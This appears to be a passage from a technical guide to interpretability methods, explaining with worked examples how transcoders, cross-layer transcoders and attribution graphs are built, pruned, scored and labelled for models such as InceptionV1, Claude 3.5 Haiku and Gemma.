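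### Reading circuits from the weights

Olah and colleagues studied connections in InceptionV1 without counting images. An edge in one of their circuits is the weight between two channels, which in a convolutional layer is a small grid of numbers showing where the earlier channel excites the later one and where it inhibits it. The edges therefore keep the sign and position that Summit discards. They are slightly idealised because many connections pass through an intermediate layer, and the calculation ignores that layer's ReLU.

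The car detector in mixed4c illustrates the method. According to *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits* (Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2024), its three largest input weights come from mixed4b channels for wheels, windows and car bodies. The grids of weights encode how these parts are arranged, with windows above wheels.

To see why position matters, suppose windows have a weight of 1 in the top half of the field and −1 in the bottom half, and wheels have the reverse. A car with activations of 2 for windows and 3 for wheels produces a total of 5. If the car is upside down, the total at the same position is −5, which the ReLU turns into 0. Summit records influences of 2 and 3 for both cars, because it takes each maximum wherever it occurs. At a position just below the upside-down car's windows, they are in the top half of the field and contribute 2. At a position just above its wheels,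 they are in the bottom half and contribute 3, but no position has a total of 5.

The evidence for the car circuit is its weights, along with pictures and photographs showing what each channel responds to. Olah and colleagues argue that such a circuit is falsifiable, because anyone who understands it should be able to predict what happens when the weights change. Their essay doesn't report testing such a prediction on the car detector.

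Researchers tested the curve detectors much more thoroughly. Olah and colleagues also used drawn curves, rotated photographs and the later features that depend on the detectors. In *Curve Circuits*, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2021) built curve detectors from scratch by setting the weights by hand. Across a range of sizes and angles, these responded to drawn curves much as InceptionV1's own detectors do. This shows that the algorithm they had read from InceptionV1's weights can detect curves, which is more than anyone has shown for the tench graph.

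However, a large weight has little effect if the earlier channel is hardly active. Rajaram and colleagues compared ways of choosing channels in a version of InceptionV1 they had retrained to recognise pairs of objects, such as a tabby cat with pyjamas. They blocked the channels each method chose for one of the objects and measured how often the network still recognised the pair.

Blocking the channels with the largest weights had a negligible effect, as did blocking random ones. Blocking the most active channels had a significant effect, and blocking those with the highest activation times gradient had a much greater one. Summit therefore uses a useful measure, activation, to choose its vertices, but not the best one. The result is evidence against choosing channels automatically by weight, but weaker evidence against the car circuit, where people also checked what each channel responds to.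 When Rajaram and colleagues applied their gradient-based method to 100 photographs of cars, it found all four channels of that circuit, along with other car detectors.

Polysemantic channels are a problem for both Summit and the weight-based circuits. Olah and colleagues point out that if two connected channels have five meanings each, the single edge between them effectively stands for 25 connections. Some features also have no channel of their own, so a graph of channels has no vertex for them. For example, in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on the network's early layers and found additional curve detectors that filled gaps between the known ones.

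## How to compute an attribution graph for a transformer

Olah and colleagues could read circuits from InceptionV1's weights because many of its channels have a recognisable meaning and neighbouring layers connect almost linearly. Transformers are harder to read because the neurons in their MLP layers are often polysemantic, and those layers apply nonlinear functions between the quantities whose connections we want to measure. Ameisen and colleagues deal with both problems by replacing the MLP layers with a network that is easier to trace.

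### How a transcoder bridges an MLP layer

Sparse autoencoders solve only the first problem. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, point out that an autoencoder's feature usually combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinearity. To find out how a feature before an MLP layer affects a feature after it, we would have to follow the effect through all those neurons, and the answer would change with the input. For example, if a neuron computes ReLU(x + y − 1), where x and y are the strengths of two features, raising x from 0 to 1 has no effect when y is 0 but raises the neuron's activation by 1 when y is 1. An attribution measured on one prompt therefore doesn't show how strongly two features are connected in general.

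A transcoder avoids this by imitating the layer as a whole. In the version that Dunefsky and colleagues use, it has one wide hidden layer and computes

z = ReLU(E x + b)

ŷ = D z + b′

where x is the input to the MLP layer, z lists the activations of the features, and ŷ approximates the layer's true output y. Each feature has an encoder vector e, a row of E, which determines how strongly the feature responds to x. It also has a decoder vector d, a column of D, which it adds to the output in proportion to its activation. Training minimises

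|y − ŷ|² + λ Σ zᵢ

The second term penalises activity, so only a few features are active at a time. A sparse autoencoder has the same form but reproduces its own input, so, unlike a transcoder's, its features describe what the stream contains rather than what the layer does.

A transcoder's output goes directly into the residual stream, and the transcoders of later layers read from that stream. If we ignore normalisation for now, the direct contribution of a feature s to the input of a later feature t at the same token position is

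zₛ × (dₛ · eₜ)

Suppose that dₛ is (1, 0) and eₜ is (0.5, 1), so their dot product is 0.5. If s has an activation of 2, it contributes 1 to the input of t. If its activation is 4 on another prompt, it contributes 2. The weight of 0.5 is the same for every prompt. The nonlinearity is now inside each feature, between its incoming and outgoing connections. A person can examine the feature at that point, which is rarely possible with the thousands of neurons it helps to replace.

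The weights can also show what a feature responds to before anyone looks at examples. Dunefsky and colleagues multiplied the encoder vector of one feature in GPT-2 small by the embedding of every token in the vocabulary. The highest-scoring tokens were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which are mostly endings of Eastern European surnames.

To compare interpretability, researchers inspected 50 random transcoder features and 50 random autoencoder features from the same layer of Pythia-410M, a small language model, without knowing which were which. They found a clear pattern in 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the autoencoder features. The samples are too small to establish that transcoders are better, but the results don't suggest that bridging the MLP layer makes features harder to understand.

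### Features that write to several layers

An attribution graph can be built with one transcoder per MLP layer, but Ameisen and colleagues use a cross-layer transcoder (CLT), whose features read from the residual stream at one layer and write to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. They chose it because several layers often carry out a single step together, for example by repeatedly amplifying the same feature. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", per-layer transcoders (PLTs) produced a path of length seven made up entirely of features for Copenhagen. The CLT reduced this path to features in layer 1.

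At layer ℓ, the CLT computes its feature activations from the stream x(ℓ):

a(ℓ) = JumpReLU(E(ℓ) x(ℓ))

JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves larger ones unchanged. With a threshold of 1, inputs of 0.8, 1.2 and 3 become 0, 1.2 and 3. An ordinary ReLU would need a negative bias to exclude the 0.8, and a bias of −1 would also reduce the 3 to 2. JumpReLU can therefore ignore weak, possibly accidental matches without weakening strong ones.

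The reconstruction of the MLP output at layer ℓ adds up what the features of that layer and all earlier layers write there:

ŷ(ℓ) = D(1→ℓ) a(1) + D(2→ℓ) a(2) + … + D(ℓ→ℓ) a(ℓ)

Suppose a feature in layer 1 has an activation of 2 and a decoder vector of (0.5, 0.5) for layer 2. A feature in layer 2 has an activation of 1 and a decoder vector of (0, 1) for the same layer. The reconstruction at layer 2 is 2 × (0.5, 0.5) + 1 × (0, 1) = (1, 2). The first feature has a separate decoder vector for layer 1, so it can have a different effect there.

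Training adjusts the features of all layers together to minimise the sum of two losses. The first is the reconstruction error:

Σ |ŷ(ℓ) − y(ℓ)|², summed over layers

If the true output in the example is (1.2, 2), layer 2 adds 0.2² = 0.04 to this loss. The second loss encourages sparsity:

λ Σ tanh(c × |dᵢ| × aᵢ), summed over all features in all layers

Here |dᵢ| is the length of feature i's decoder vectors joined end to end, and λ and c are constants that the researchers choose. The function tanh rises almost in proportion to small values but levels off at 1. If c and |dᵢ| are both 1, the tanh term is 0.10, 0.76, 0.995 and nearly 1 for activations of 0.1, 1, 3 and 6. Tripling an activation from 1 to 3 therefore raises the penalty much less than activating a second feature at strength 1. By contrast, the penalty of Dunefsky and colleagues is twice as large for an activation of 6 as for one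 of 3. The factor |dᵢ| prevents a CLT from lowering the penalty by shrinking its activations and lengthening its decoder vectors to compensate.

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs on an 18-layer research model and on Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model from 2024. The largest CLT for the research model had 10 million features and trained on about 3 billion tokens, and the largest for Haiku had 30 million features and trained on about 16 billion tokens.

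### The replacement model and how closely it matches

To turn a CLT into a replacement model, we run the original transformer, but at each MLP layer we compute the activations of the CLT features that read there, then overwrite the layer's output with the CLT's reconstruction. Attention works as usual, although its inputs differ slightly from those in the original model.

With the largest CLT on the 18-layer model, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. The prompts were harder than average, because Ameisen and colleagues kept only those on which the original model predicted the correct token with less than 80% confidence. The test is also strict because errors can grow from layer to layer. Each layer's reconstruction errors change the next layer's inputs, and the CLT was not trained on such altered inputs.

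The same CLT had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5% when measured layer by layer on the original model's own activations, with an average of 88 active features per token. The largest CLT for Haiku had a higher error, 21.7%, even though it used more features per token (235). These averages don't show whether the error matters on a particular prompt.

### A replacement model for one prompt

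An imperfect copy that disagrees with the original on half the test prompts is a poor basis for explaining a particular answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore build a local replacement model for each prompt they study. Ameisen and colleagues describe three steps:

1. Replace the MLP layers with the CLT, as before.
2. Run the original model on the prompt, record its attention patterns and normalisation denominators, and use these recorded values instead of computing new ones.
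3. At every layer and token position, subtract the CLT's output from the true MLP output and add the difference back as a constant.

The second step makes attention linear by fixing each head's attention weights at the values they took on this prompt. If a head gave some position a weight of 0.4, the weight stays at 0.4 even if the residual stream changes, so doubling the head's input from that position doubles the position's contribution to the head's output. Normalisation likewise becomes multiplication by a recorded constant. Because the attention weights are fixed, the graph can show what information a head moved but not why the head attended to that position.

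For the third step, suppose the true MLP output at some position is (3, 1) and the CLT produces (2.5, 1.5). The error is (0.5, −0.5), and adding it to the CLT's output restores (3, 1).

The local replacement model's output therefore matches the original's exactly. Both models start with the same embeddings, and the first attention layer adds the same vectors to the residual stream in both because the replacement model uses the recorded attention weights. The CLT's output plus the error equals the original MLP layer's output, so the second layer starts from an identical stream. The same argument applies to each later layer, up to the logits.

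This match isn't evidence that the CLT captures the model's mechanism, because it would be just as exact with a useless CLT. If the CLT produced (0, 0) at that position, the error would be (3, 1). The sum would still be correct and the logits would still match exactly, but the graph would explain nothing. Even a CLT with small errors might reach the right outputs by different steps from the original model.

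Ameisen and colleagues compare the local replacement model to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function near one point. For example, the tangent to x² at x = 2 is 4x − 4. Both equal 4 at x = 2, but at x = 3 the tangent equals 8 and x² equals 9. Similarly, the local replacement model and the original can diverge as soon as someone changes an internal value, so researchers can test whether the two compute alike by making such changes.

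### Nodes

The graph depicts the local replacement model, with nodes for output tokens, active features, token embeddings and errors. Ameisen and colleagues include enough output tokens to cover 95% of the probability, up to ten. In the cases they studied, this took fewer than three. A feature that is active at two token positions has two nodes. Each error node covers one layer at one token position. It has outgoing edges but no incoming ones, because the method doesn't explain where the error came from.

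### Edges, with a worked example

An edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

A(s→t) = aₛ × w(s→t)

where aₛ is the source's activation and w(s→t) adds up all the linear paths from the source's decoder vectors to the target's encoder vector. At each layer, a path either stays in the residual stream, which leaves the vector unchanged, or goes through an attention head. The head multiplies the vector by a fixed matrix and by the recorded attention weight, and may carry it to a later token position. No path passes through another MLP layer or feature. An effect that does so appears in the graph as a chain of several edges.

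Take the two features from before, with a decoder vector of (1, 0) for s, an encoder vector of (0.5, 1) for t and an activation of 2 for s. Both are at the same token position, and one attention head lies between them. There are two paths:

- The direct path has a weight of (1, 0) · (0.5, 1) = 0.5.
- The head's matrix turns (1, 0) into (0, 1), whose dot product with (0.5, 1) is 1.0. The head gives its own position an attention weight of 0.4, so this path has a weight of 0.4 × 1.0 = 0.4.

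The total weight is 0.9, and the edge is 2 × 0.9 = 1.8. If s were at an earlier position than t, the direct path wouldn't exist, because only attention moves information between positions.

With a CLT, the calculation also adds up everything the source writes before the target reads. If s is in layer 3 and t is in layer 6, the paths start from the decoder vectors of s for layers 3, 4 and 5. The vector for layer 6 is excluded because t reads the stream just before that layer's MLP output is added. The edge weight combines all of these paths, so you can't tell from it which attention head, if any, carried the effect.

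Edges from embeddings and errors work in the same way, except that the embedding or error vector itself takes the place of the activation and decoder vectors. Suppose that the target in the example also gets 0.3 from a token's embedding and −0.1 from an error node. Its total input is then

1.8 + 0.3 − 0.1 = 2.0

A feature's incoming edges always add up to its input, apart from a constant if the transcoder has bias terms. Because attribution here divides a known total, it doesn't require choosing a path or a baseline.

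However, the edges divide up the feature's input, not its activation. Suppose the target has a JumpReLU threshold of 1.5 and an input of 2.0, of which the source contributes 1.8. The input is above the threshold, so the activation is also 2.0. Without the source, the input would be 0.2 and the activation would be 0, so removing an edge of 1.8 lowers the activation by 2.0. If the threshold were 2.5, the feature would be inactive and the graph would omit it, however large the individual contributions were.

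In the graph for the acronym "DAG", one late feature promotes "DA" as part of an acronym. Its largest inputs are an early feature for the word "digital" (0.098), an early feature for "analyses" (0.083), and an error node from layer 12 (0.071). The largest negative input (−0.020) comes from a feature for saying a short acronym. The first two inputs fit the expected explanation well, but the error node leaves part of the feature's activation unexplained.

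### Computing all the edges

*circuit-tracer* (Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues, 2025) describes how to find all the edges into a target with a single backward pass, which is faster than switching off the features one at a time and rerunning the model for each. The pass computes gradients backwards from the target's encoder vector, rather than from the model's output, and treats the recorded attention weights, the normalisation and the MLP outputs as constants. At every earlier layer and position, it produces a vector that shows how changes in the residual stream there would affect the target. The dot product of this vector with each source's output gives the edge weight, which is exact for the local replacement model.

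Computing the graph takes longer as the number of active features grows. With 88 active features per token, a 20-token prompt has 1,760 feature nodes and more than 1.5 million pairs of them, although many pairs can't have an edge because information only flows to later layers and to the same or later positions. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output nodes and compute the inputs of the most influential features first. The resulting graph is still too large to read without pruning.

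### What a cross-layer transcoder costs

Training the CLT takes the most compute. For Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google with about 2 billion parameters, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training a CLT with 2 million features on 1 billion tokens would take about 210 hours on an H100, a high-end GPU. For the 9-billion-parameter version, training a CLT with 5 million features on 3 billion tokens would take about 3,844 hours. Once somebody has trained the CLT, others can use it for any number of prompts.

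CLTs need more resources than PLTs mainly because each CLT feature has a separate decoder vector for every layer it writes to. Consider a 16-layer model whose residual stream has 2,048 values, with 65,536 features per layer. PLTs would have about 2.1 billion parameters in their encoders and the same number in their decoders, for a total of 4.3 billion. In a CLT, the features of the first layer write to 16 layers, those of the second to 15, and so on. This requires 136 decoder matrices instead of 16, which raises the total to 20.4 billion parameters. Another practical advantage of PLTs is that they can be trained a few layers at a time.

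Storage is another obstacle. For the same model, the inputs and outputs of all MLP layers take up 16 × 2 × 2,048 × 2 bytes, or about 131 kilobytes, per token. A billion tokens would fill 131 terabytes. In their 2025 review of replications, Lindsey, Nanda and McGrath report a similar figure of more than 130 terabytes for a Llama model of this size. Most researchers therefore keep only a small, constantly refilled store of activations.

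### Cross-layer or per-layer

Ameisen and colleagues report that CLTs outperformed PLTs with the same number of features on all their measures of reconstruction, sparsity and interpretability. In graphs of one prompt about capital cities, the average path from input to output had 2.3 steps with a CLT and 3.7 with PLTs. For another prompt, the replacement score, which is the share of influence on the output that comes from tokens rather than errors, was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with PLTs. When both were trained with the same amount of compute, the advantage was smaller, with CLTs doing better on some measures and about equally well on others.

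The replications broadly agree. On GPT-2 and a small Llama model, Lindsey and colleagues found that CLTs generally gave better graphs even with equal parameter counts, but that PLTs were not dramatically worse. On a vision transformer, *Can Cross-Layer Transcoders Replace Vision Transformer Activations?* (2026) found very similar classification results with both kinds. Both came close to the original model when they replaced only the late layers and did worse when they replaced all layers for all tokens. PLTs are therefore a reasonable choice when computing power is limited, though they produce longer chains of similar features.

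The replications also tested designs meant to use less compute or work better, including the skip transcoder, which adds a direct linear connection from a transcoder's input to its output. It reconstructed MLP outputs more accurately but did not generally produce better graphs. Lindsey and colleagues suspect that the skip connection passes on errors from earlier layers.

Another experiment trained the transcoders further to match the original model's predictions. This reduced the KL divergence, a measure of how much two sets of probabilities differ, from 0.33 to 0.20, but the replacement score fell slightly, from 0.723 to 0.705. A replacement model can therefore match the original's predictions more closely without providing a more complete account of how they arise.

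The choice of activation function mattered less. JumpReLU did best in CLTs but needed careful tuning. TopK, which keeps only the k largest activations, was nearly as good and lets the user set the sparsity directly. Lindsey and colleagues also advise training with five to ten times as many active features as the final graph should contain, then pruning the excess.

### Whether neurons were good enough after all

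Using the model's own neurons instead of a transcoder takes the least compute. Ameisen and colleagues tested this by setting all neuron activations below a threshold to zero, since strong activations are easier to interpret than weak ones. The resulting replacement models were much worse than those with CLTs or PLTs. Two papers from 2026 suggest that neurons compare better with transcoders than this result implies.

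Earlier comparisons used the output of an MLP layer, in which the layer's second matrix has mixed the neurons together. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that they should have used the activations of the neurons themselves. In Llama 3.1 8B, circuits made of neuron activations were about 100 times smaller than equally good circuits made of MLP outputs.

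Researchers tested the circuits on subject–verb agreement, as in "The parents are". They chose the neurons with the highest attributions, set all others to their average activation, and measured the difference between the logits of the right and wrong verb forms. If this difference is 4 in the intact model, 0 with every neuron at its average and 3.8 with only the chosen neurons working normally, the circuit's faithfulness is 3.8 / 4 = 0.95. About 200 neurons were enough for nearly perfect faithfulness, roughly matching circuits made of sparse autoencoder features. The comparison covered four simple sentence patterns and did not include CLTs.

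Arora and colleagues compute attributions much as Ameisen and colleagues do, by holding attention and normalisation constant. But each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two quantities, and their method doesn't use a transcoder to bypass that product, so they halve the gradient. If the product is 2 × 3 = 6, activation times gradient gives each factor a credit of 6, for a total of 12. Halving the gradient gives each factor 3, so the total is correct. Splitting the credit equally is a convention for resolving the path-dependence of products.

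Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, found that many transcoder features are nearly copies of single neurons. They call a feature a neuron feature if its encoder and decoder vectors both have a cosine similarity above 0.6 or 0.7 with the corresponding vectors of one neuron. Across 13 open transcoders, neuron features made up a minority of the dictionary but typically about half of the activations in late layers. In attribution graphs, they accounted for at least 40% of the nodes in the last third of the layers for all but one transcoder. They were much rarer in early layers.

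Shabalin and Piotrowski also tested thresholded neurons, keeping only the most active ones in Gemma 3 4B. The results were poor at first, as in the test by Ameisen and colleagues. But after they trained a single linear map to correct the output, the replacement model's predictions were closer to the original's than with transcoders, although its reconstruction error was still much higher than theirs. Shabalin and Piotrowski conclude that some of what transcoders reconstruct has little effect on the model's behaviour.

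Transcoders still have some advantages over neurons. The texts that activate a neuron very strongly are about as easy to recognise as those for a transcoder feature, but the neuron is less consistent over its whole range of activations. Transcoders are also better at representing rare, specific things. When Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for features that detect particular two-word phrases, the best transcoder feature responded most strongly to the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, while the best neuron almost never did.

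However, the remaining transcoder features are less stable. In one dictionary of about 65,000 features, about 13,000 had a close counterpart in a second dictionary trained from a different random start, and 9,600 of those were neuron features. If a graph depends on other features, a second transcoder might describe the same computation with different units. Neurons are therefore a serious alternative for late layers, since they need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error if we keep all of them. For early layers and fine distinctions, the case for transcoders is still stronger.

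### Software in 2026

Few people need to write this procedure themselves, because the open-source library circuit-tracer, which two Anthropic fellows developed, computes a graph from a prompt, a model and a set of transcoders. It also prunes and displays the graph and lets the user change feature activations. As a test, Hanna and colleagues gave Gemma 2 2B a prompt about the capital of the state containing Dallas. They found features for Texas in the graph between "Dallas" and the answer "Austin", as earlier work had found in Claude 3.5 Haiku.

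The library keeps most of the transcoder's weights on disk and loads only those it needs, so a GPU with 15 gigabytes of memory is enough for Gemma 2 2B. Larger models may need 40 gigabytes. By default, the library includes at most 7,500 feature nodes in the graph. At 100 active features per token, a 75-token prompt would reach that limit.

Decode Research now maintains circuit-tracer, which has supported CLTs since August 2025. Releases in early 2026 added more models, TopK transcoders and a wider choice of targets. Users can now trace the difference between two logits, for example to study why a model scores "Austin" above "Dallas", and not just why "Austin" has a high score. The January release also fixed a bug that had made error nodes too large in graphs with skip transcoders. Older skip-transcoder graphs for Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 may therefore show too much unexplained computation.

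The package page for *circuit-tracer* lists CLTs for Gemma 2 2B, Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-OSS 20B. PLTs are available for more models, including Qwen 3 up to 14 billion parameters and Gemma 3 up to 27 billion. The package on that page comes from another developer's copy of the project. The official version is available from Decode Research's repository.

The Gemma 3 transcoders come from Google. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders and skip transcoders for every layer of five sizes of the model. The model card for Google's *gemma scope 2 4b it* also lists cross-layer transcoders (CLTs).

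Decode Research's website Neuronpedia lets people use circuit-tracer without installing it. A visitor types a prompt for Gemma 2 2B or Qwen 3 4B and gets an interactive graph with feature descriptions written by a language model. Users had generated more than 7,000 graphs there by the time of the 2025 review.

Training a new CLT takes more effort, and circuit-tracer doesn't do it. In *CLT-Forge*, Draye, Palit and colleagues (2026) present an open library that covers the whole process, from storing activations to describing features, and passes the finished CLT to circuit-tracer. They trained a CLT for Llama 3.2 1B on 300 million tokens in 17 hours, using eight H100s. It had the same dimensions as the 16-layer example above.

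Compression reduced the stored activations for that run to about 4 terabytes, but rounding the values to eight bits introduced an error of 12.5%. Draye and colleagues report that their CLTs for GPT-2 and Llama explain about 70% to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs, with replacement scores of about 0.8. For people with fewer GPUs, Neuronpedia's *The Residual Stream* recommends clt-training, a library from the research group EleutherAI. It computes activations during training instead of storing them.

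## How to prune, label and read a graph

The full attribution graph for even a short prompt can have millions of edges. *Automatically Interpreting Attribution Graphs via Probe Prompting* (Birardi and Paulo, 2026) puts the number of feature nodes for a short factual prompt in Gemma 2 2B at 600 to 5,000. To make such a graph readable, a program first removes the nodes and edges that matter least to the output. A person then works out what the remaining features respond to and groups those that play the same role.

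### How much each node matters

Ameisen and colleagues rank nodes by their influence on the output, which includes indirect effects through other nodes. They first replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then divide each node's incoming edges by their sum. If a feature receives 5, −3 and 2 from three sources, the shares are 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2. The matrix A holds these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source.

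The strength of a path is the product of the shares along it. A contains the strengths of all paths with one edge, A² adds up those of all paths with two edges, and so on. The total influence of every node on every other is therefore

B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The sum has a last non-zero term because no path ever returns to a node it has left. The right-hand side gives the same result with a single matrix inversion, since multiplying I + A + A² + … by I − A cancels everything except I.

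Suppose that a logit gets 0.75 of its input from a feature F and 0.25 from an error node, and that F gets 0.8 of its input from a token's embedding and 0.2 from another error node. F then has an influence of 0.75 on the logit, and the first error node has 0.25. The embedding and the second error node reach the logit only through F, so their influences are 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.6 and 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15. If the graph has several output tokens, a node's influence is its average influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

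Because of the absolute values, influence measures how much a node contributes but not in which direction. If two features contribute 5 and −5 to a target that has no other inputs, each gets a share of 0.5, although removing both would leave the target's input unchanged. Ameisen and colleagues mention setting negative weights to zero as an alternative, but the measure would then ignore inhibition.

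### Removing nodes and edges

The pruning program sorts the nodes by influence and keeps the highest ones as long as their combined share of the total stays within a threshold, 0.8 by default. In the example, the four influences add up to 1.75, and F and the embedding account for 1.35 of that, or 77%. Adding the next node would raise the share to 91%, so the program keeps only F, the embedding and the logit.

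The total is more than 1 because the embedding's influence through F is counted once for the embedding and once for F. A threshold of 0.8 therefore doesn't mean the pruned graph accounts for exactly 80% of the output, and Ameisen and colleagues offer that interpretation only as a very rough guide.

The program then recalculates the shares among the remaining nodes and scores each edge by multiplying its share by the influence of the node it enters. It keeps the highest-scoring edges that together make up 98% of the total score. With these defaults, which Hanna and colleagues also use in circuit-tracer, pruning typically leaves about 10% of the nodes and 0.2% of the edges. Ameisen and colleagues call the thresholds arbitrary and chose them by hand to keep the important paths while making the graph small enough to read.

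### Two scores for what the graph accounts for

In the example, the replacement score, the share of influence that comes from tokens rather than errors, is 0.6 / (0.6 + 0.25 + 0.15) = 0.60. The completeness score looks at one step at a time. As Ameisen and colleagues define it, it is the fraction of incoming edges that come from features or embeddings, weighted by the influence of the node they enter. The logit has a weight of 1 and gets 0.75 of its input from such sources, while F has a weight of 0.75 and gets 0.8. The completeness score is

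(1 × 0.75 + 0.75 × 0.8) / (1 + 0.75) = 0.77

Completeness gives partial credit to a path that begins at an error node, because its later edges still count. The gap between completeness and the replacement score widens as paths get longer. If every node gets 80% of its input from features or embeddings, completeness is 0.80 regardless of path length, while the replacement score is 0.8² = 0.64 if all paths have two edges and 0.8⁴ = 0.41 if they have four.

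On the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", the replacement score was 0.61 with a CLT and 0.37 with PLTs, though completeness was almost equal, at 0.80 and 0.78. The replacement scores probably differ so much because the longer paths of PLTs give errors more opportunities to enter.

After pruning, both scores must count the removed nodes as errors. If we deleted the two error nodes from the example and recalculated the shares, F would supply all of the logit's input, the embedding would supply all of F's input, and both scores would rise to 1. Lindsey and colleagues prevent this by adding the output of each removed feature to the error node at the same layer and token position.

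Ameisen and colleagues prune the graph for one prompt, about an invented "International Advanced Security Group". The table shows how completeness falls as they prune more heavily.

| Node threshold | Nodes left | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 236 | 0.87 |
| 0.9 | 137 | 0.83 |
| 0.8 (default) | 55 | 0.70 |
| 0.7 | 27 | 0.58 |

Pruning the graph from 236 to 137 nodes lowers completeness by 0.04, or about 0.0004 per node removed. Pruning it from 55 to 27 lowers completeness by 0.12, about ten times as much per node. Given these results, it seems reasonable to find the main paths in a small graph first and then check them in a larger one, though the table doesn't show which threshold is correct.

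A high score doesn't mean that people can understand the features or that the original model computes in the same way. The scores also don't apply to the simplified diagrams that papers usually print, which show only part of the pruned graph. Ameisen and colleagues deliberately leave these diagrams unscored because the diagrams omit necessary but uninteresting parts, such as features that indicate the prompt is a maths problem.

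### Labelling features

A reader labels a feature by looking at the texts in which it is most active, some in which it is weakly active, and the tokens whose logits it directly raises or lowers. Input and output features are fairly easy to label. Input features, common in early layers, respond to particular words. For example, one feature in the acronym graph is active on "digital" and related words such as "digitize", so it is labeled "digital". Output features, common in late layers, promote particular next tokens and are labeled "say X".

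The feature labelled "say DAG" shows why both kinds of evidence help. The words in its examples vary widely and include "Aquadag", a conductive coating, and the Dutch surname "Mesdag". In each case, the feature becomes active just before the letters "dag", which is also the token it promotes most. The examples don't suggest a special connection with acronyms.

Features in the middle layers are harder to label. One is active on the first letter or two of an unfinished acronym after an opening bracket, whatever the letters are, so Ameisen and colleagues label it as continuing an acronym. Another is active at the start of acronyms whose second letter is D. Many, but not all, of the tokens it promotes also have D as their second letter. A feature this far from the output acts partly through later features, so its direct effect on the logits shows only part of what it does. A third feature is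 active on capital letters that don't form acronyms and suppresses tokens that look like parts of acronyms. Its examples otherwise have little in common, so its label, "suppressing acronyms", is tentative.

### Grouping features into supernodes

Even a pruned graph often has several features that do nearly the same thing. When Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during", they found several apparent "say during" features, but none was active on all twelve. A reader who treated each of these features as a separate step would get a needlessly complicated account.

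Related features can be grouped into supernodes. In the acronym graph, three features respond to "digital" in different contexts or with different capitalisation. They form one supernode because all three have positive edges to the same later features, and the word matters on this prompt only because it starts with D. Ameisen and colleagues group features that have similar examples, effects or connections, depending on the claim they want to make. They prefer members that promote each other and affect later nodes in the same direction.

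A supernode's label applies only to the prompt being graphed. In a graph about which sport Michael Jordan plays, the "Michael Jordan" supernode includes a polysemantic feature that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to his name. The feature belongs there because "synergy" isn't in the prompt, but the label would be wrong in a text about company mergers.

To draw an edge between two supernodes, Ameisen and colleagues average the connections into the target's members, giving more weight to members that get more of their input from outside the group. Suppose a target supernode has two members, which get 0.5 and 0.1 of their input from the source supernode. If the first gets all its input from outside its own group and the second only a fifth, the edge is (1 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.1) / 1.2 = 0.43, compared with 0.3 for a plain average. The weighting is used so that a feature that gets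 most of its input from its own group doesn't make the connection look weak.

### Reading the acronym graph

On the prompt "The National Digital Analytics Group (N", the 18-layer model gives "DAG" a probability of 99%. A reader starts at that output and follows the strongest edges backwards, first to "say DAG", then to features that promote a letter in a given position, such as "say _A", or two letters, such as "say DA_". From there, edges run back to the supernodes for "Digital", "Analytics" and "Group". Each word also has a direct edge to the output, representing information that attention heads carry there without going through another feature. Other features indicate that the text is in an acronym and that the acronym starts with N.

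When Ameisen and colleagues reversed the activations of the "Group" supernode, the probability of "DAG" fell from 99% to 1% and "ADA" became the most likely answer, at 85%.

The simplified diagram leaves out a good deal, including the strongest input to the "say DAG" feature. This input is inhibitory (−0.153) and comes from an early feature for an "n" at the start of a word, which belongs to none of the diagram's supernodes. The explanation can still be right, because the largest positive inputs fit it (0.068 from a "say D_" feature, 0.065 from "say _A" and 0.058 from "say DA_") and the "say DAG" feature is active despite the inhibition. But a reader who saw only the diagram wouldn't know about the inhibition.

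The word "National" has hardly any influence in the graph, although its initial comes first in the acronym. The prompt already supplies the N, so the model doesn't need to produce it. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where attention heads attend, which the graph doesn't explain.

### Labels that turned out to be wrong

Readers can rarely check a label against every relevant input, but they can for two-digit addition. Ameisen and colleagues ran Claude 3.5 Haiku on all 10,000 prompts of the form "calc: a+b=", with a and b from 0 to 99, and plotted each feature's activation on a 100-by-100 grid. A feature for a property of the sum appears as diagonal lines, because all pairs with the same sum lie on a diagonal. A feature for one of the two numbers appears as horizontal or vertical stripes.

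The plots revealed many mistakes in labels based on text examples alone. One feature detects that one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, but Ameisen and colleagues had thought it detected sums ending in 5, because of what came next in the examples. Every sum of such numbers ends in 5, so looking at more texts in which the feature is active would never reveal the mistake. Of the 10,000 prompts, 1,000 have a sum ending in 5. If the feature requires the first number to end in 6 and the second in 9, it is active on only 100 of these. Under the wrong label, it would also be active on the other 900, such as 32 + 43.

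Ameisen and colleagues also had trouble telling apart features that respond to narrower and wider ranges of numbers. Some features seemed to respond only to certain numbers, perhaps just because those numbers were common in the dataset. They expect labels to be even less precise for subjects such as the many gradations of refusal, where nobody can list all the inputs.

Standard automatic tests can miss such errors. In one test that Ameisen and colleagues used, Claude sees examples for two randomly chosen features and must decide which feature some new examples belong to. The wrong label would usually pass, because "sums ending in 5" is enough to distinguish an arithmetic feature from, say, a chemistry feature.

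### Automating labels and groups

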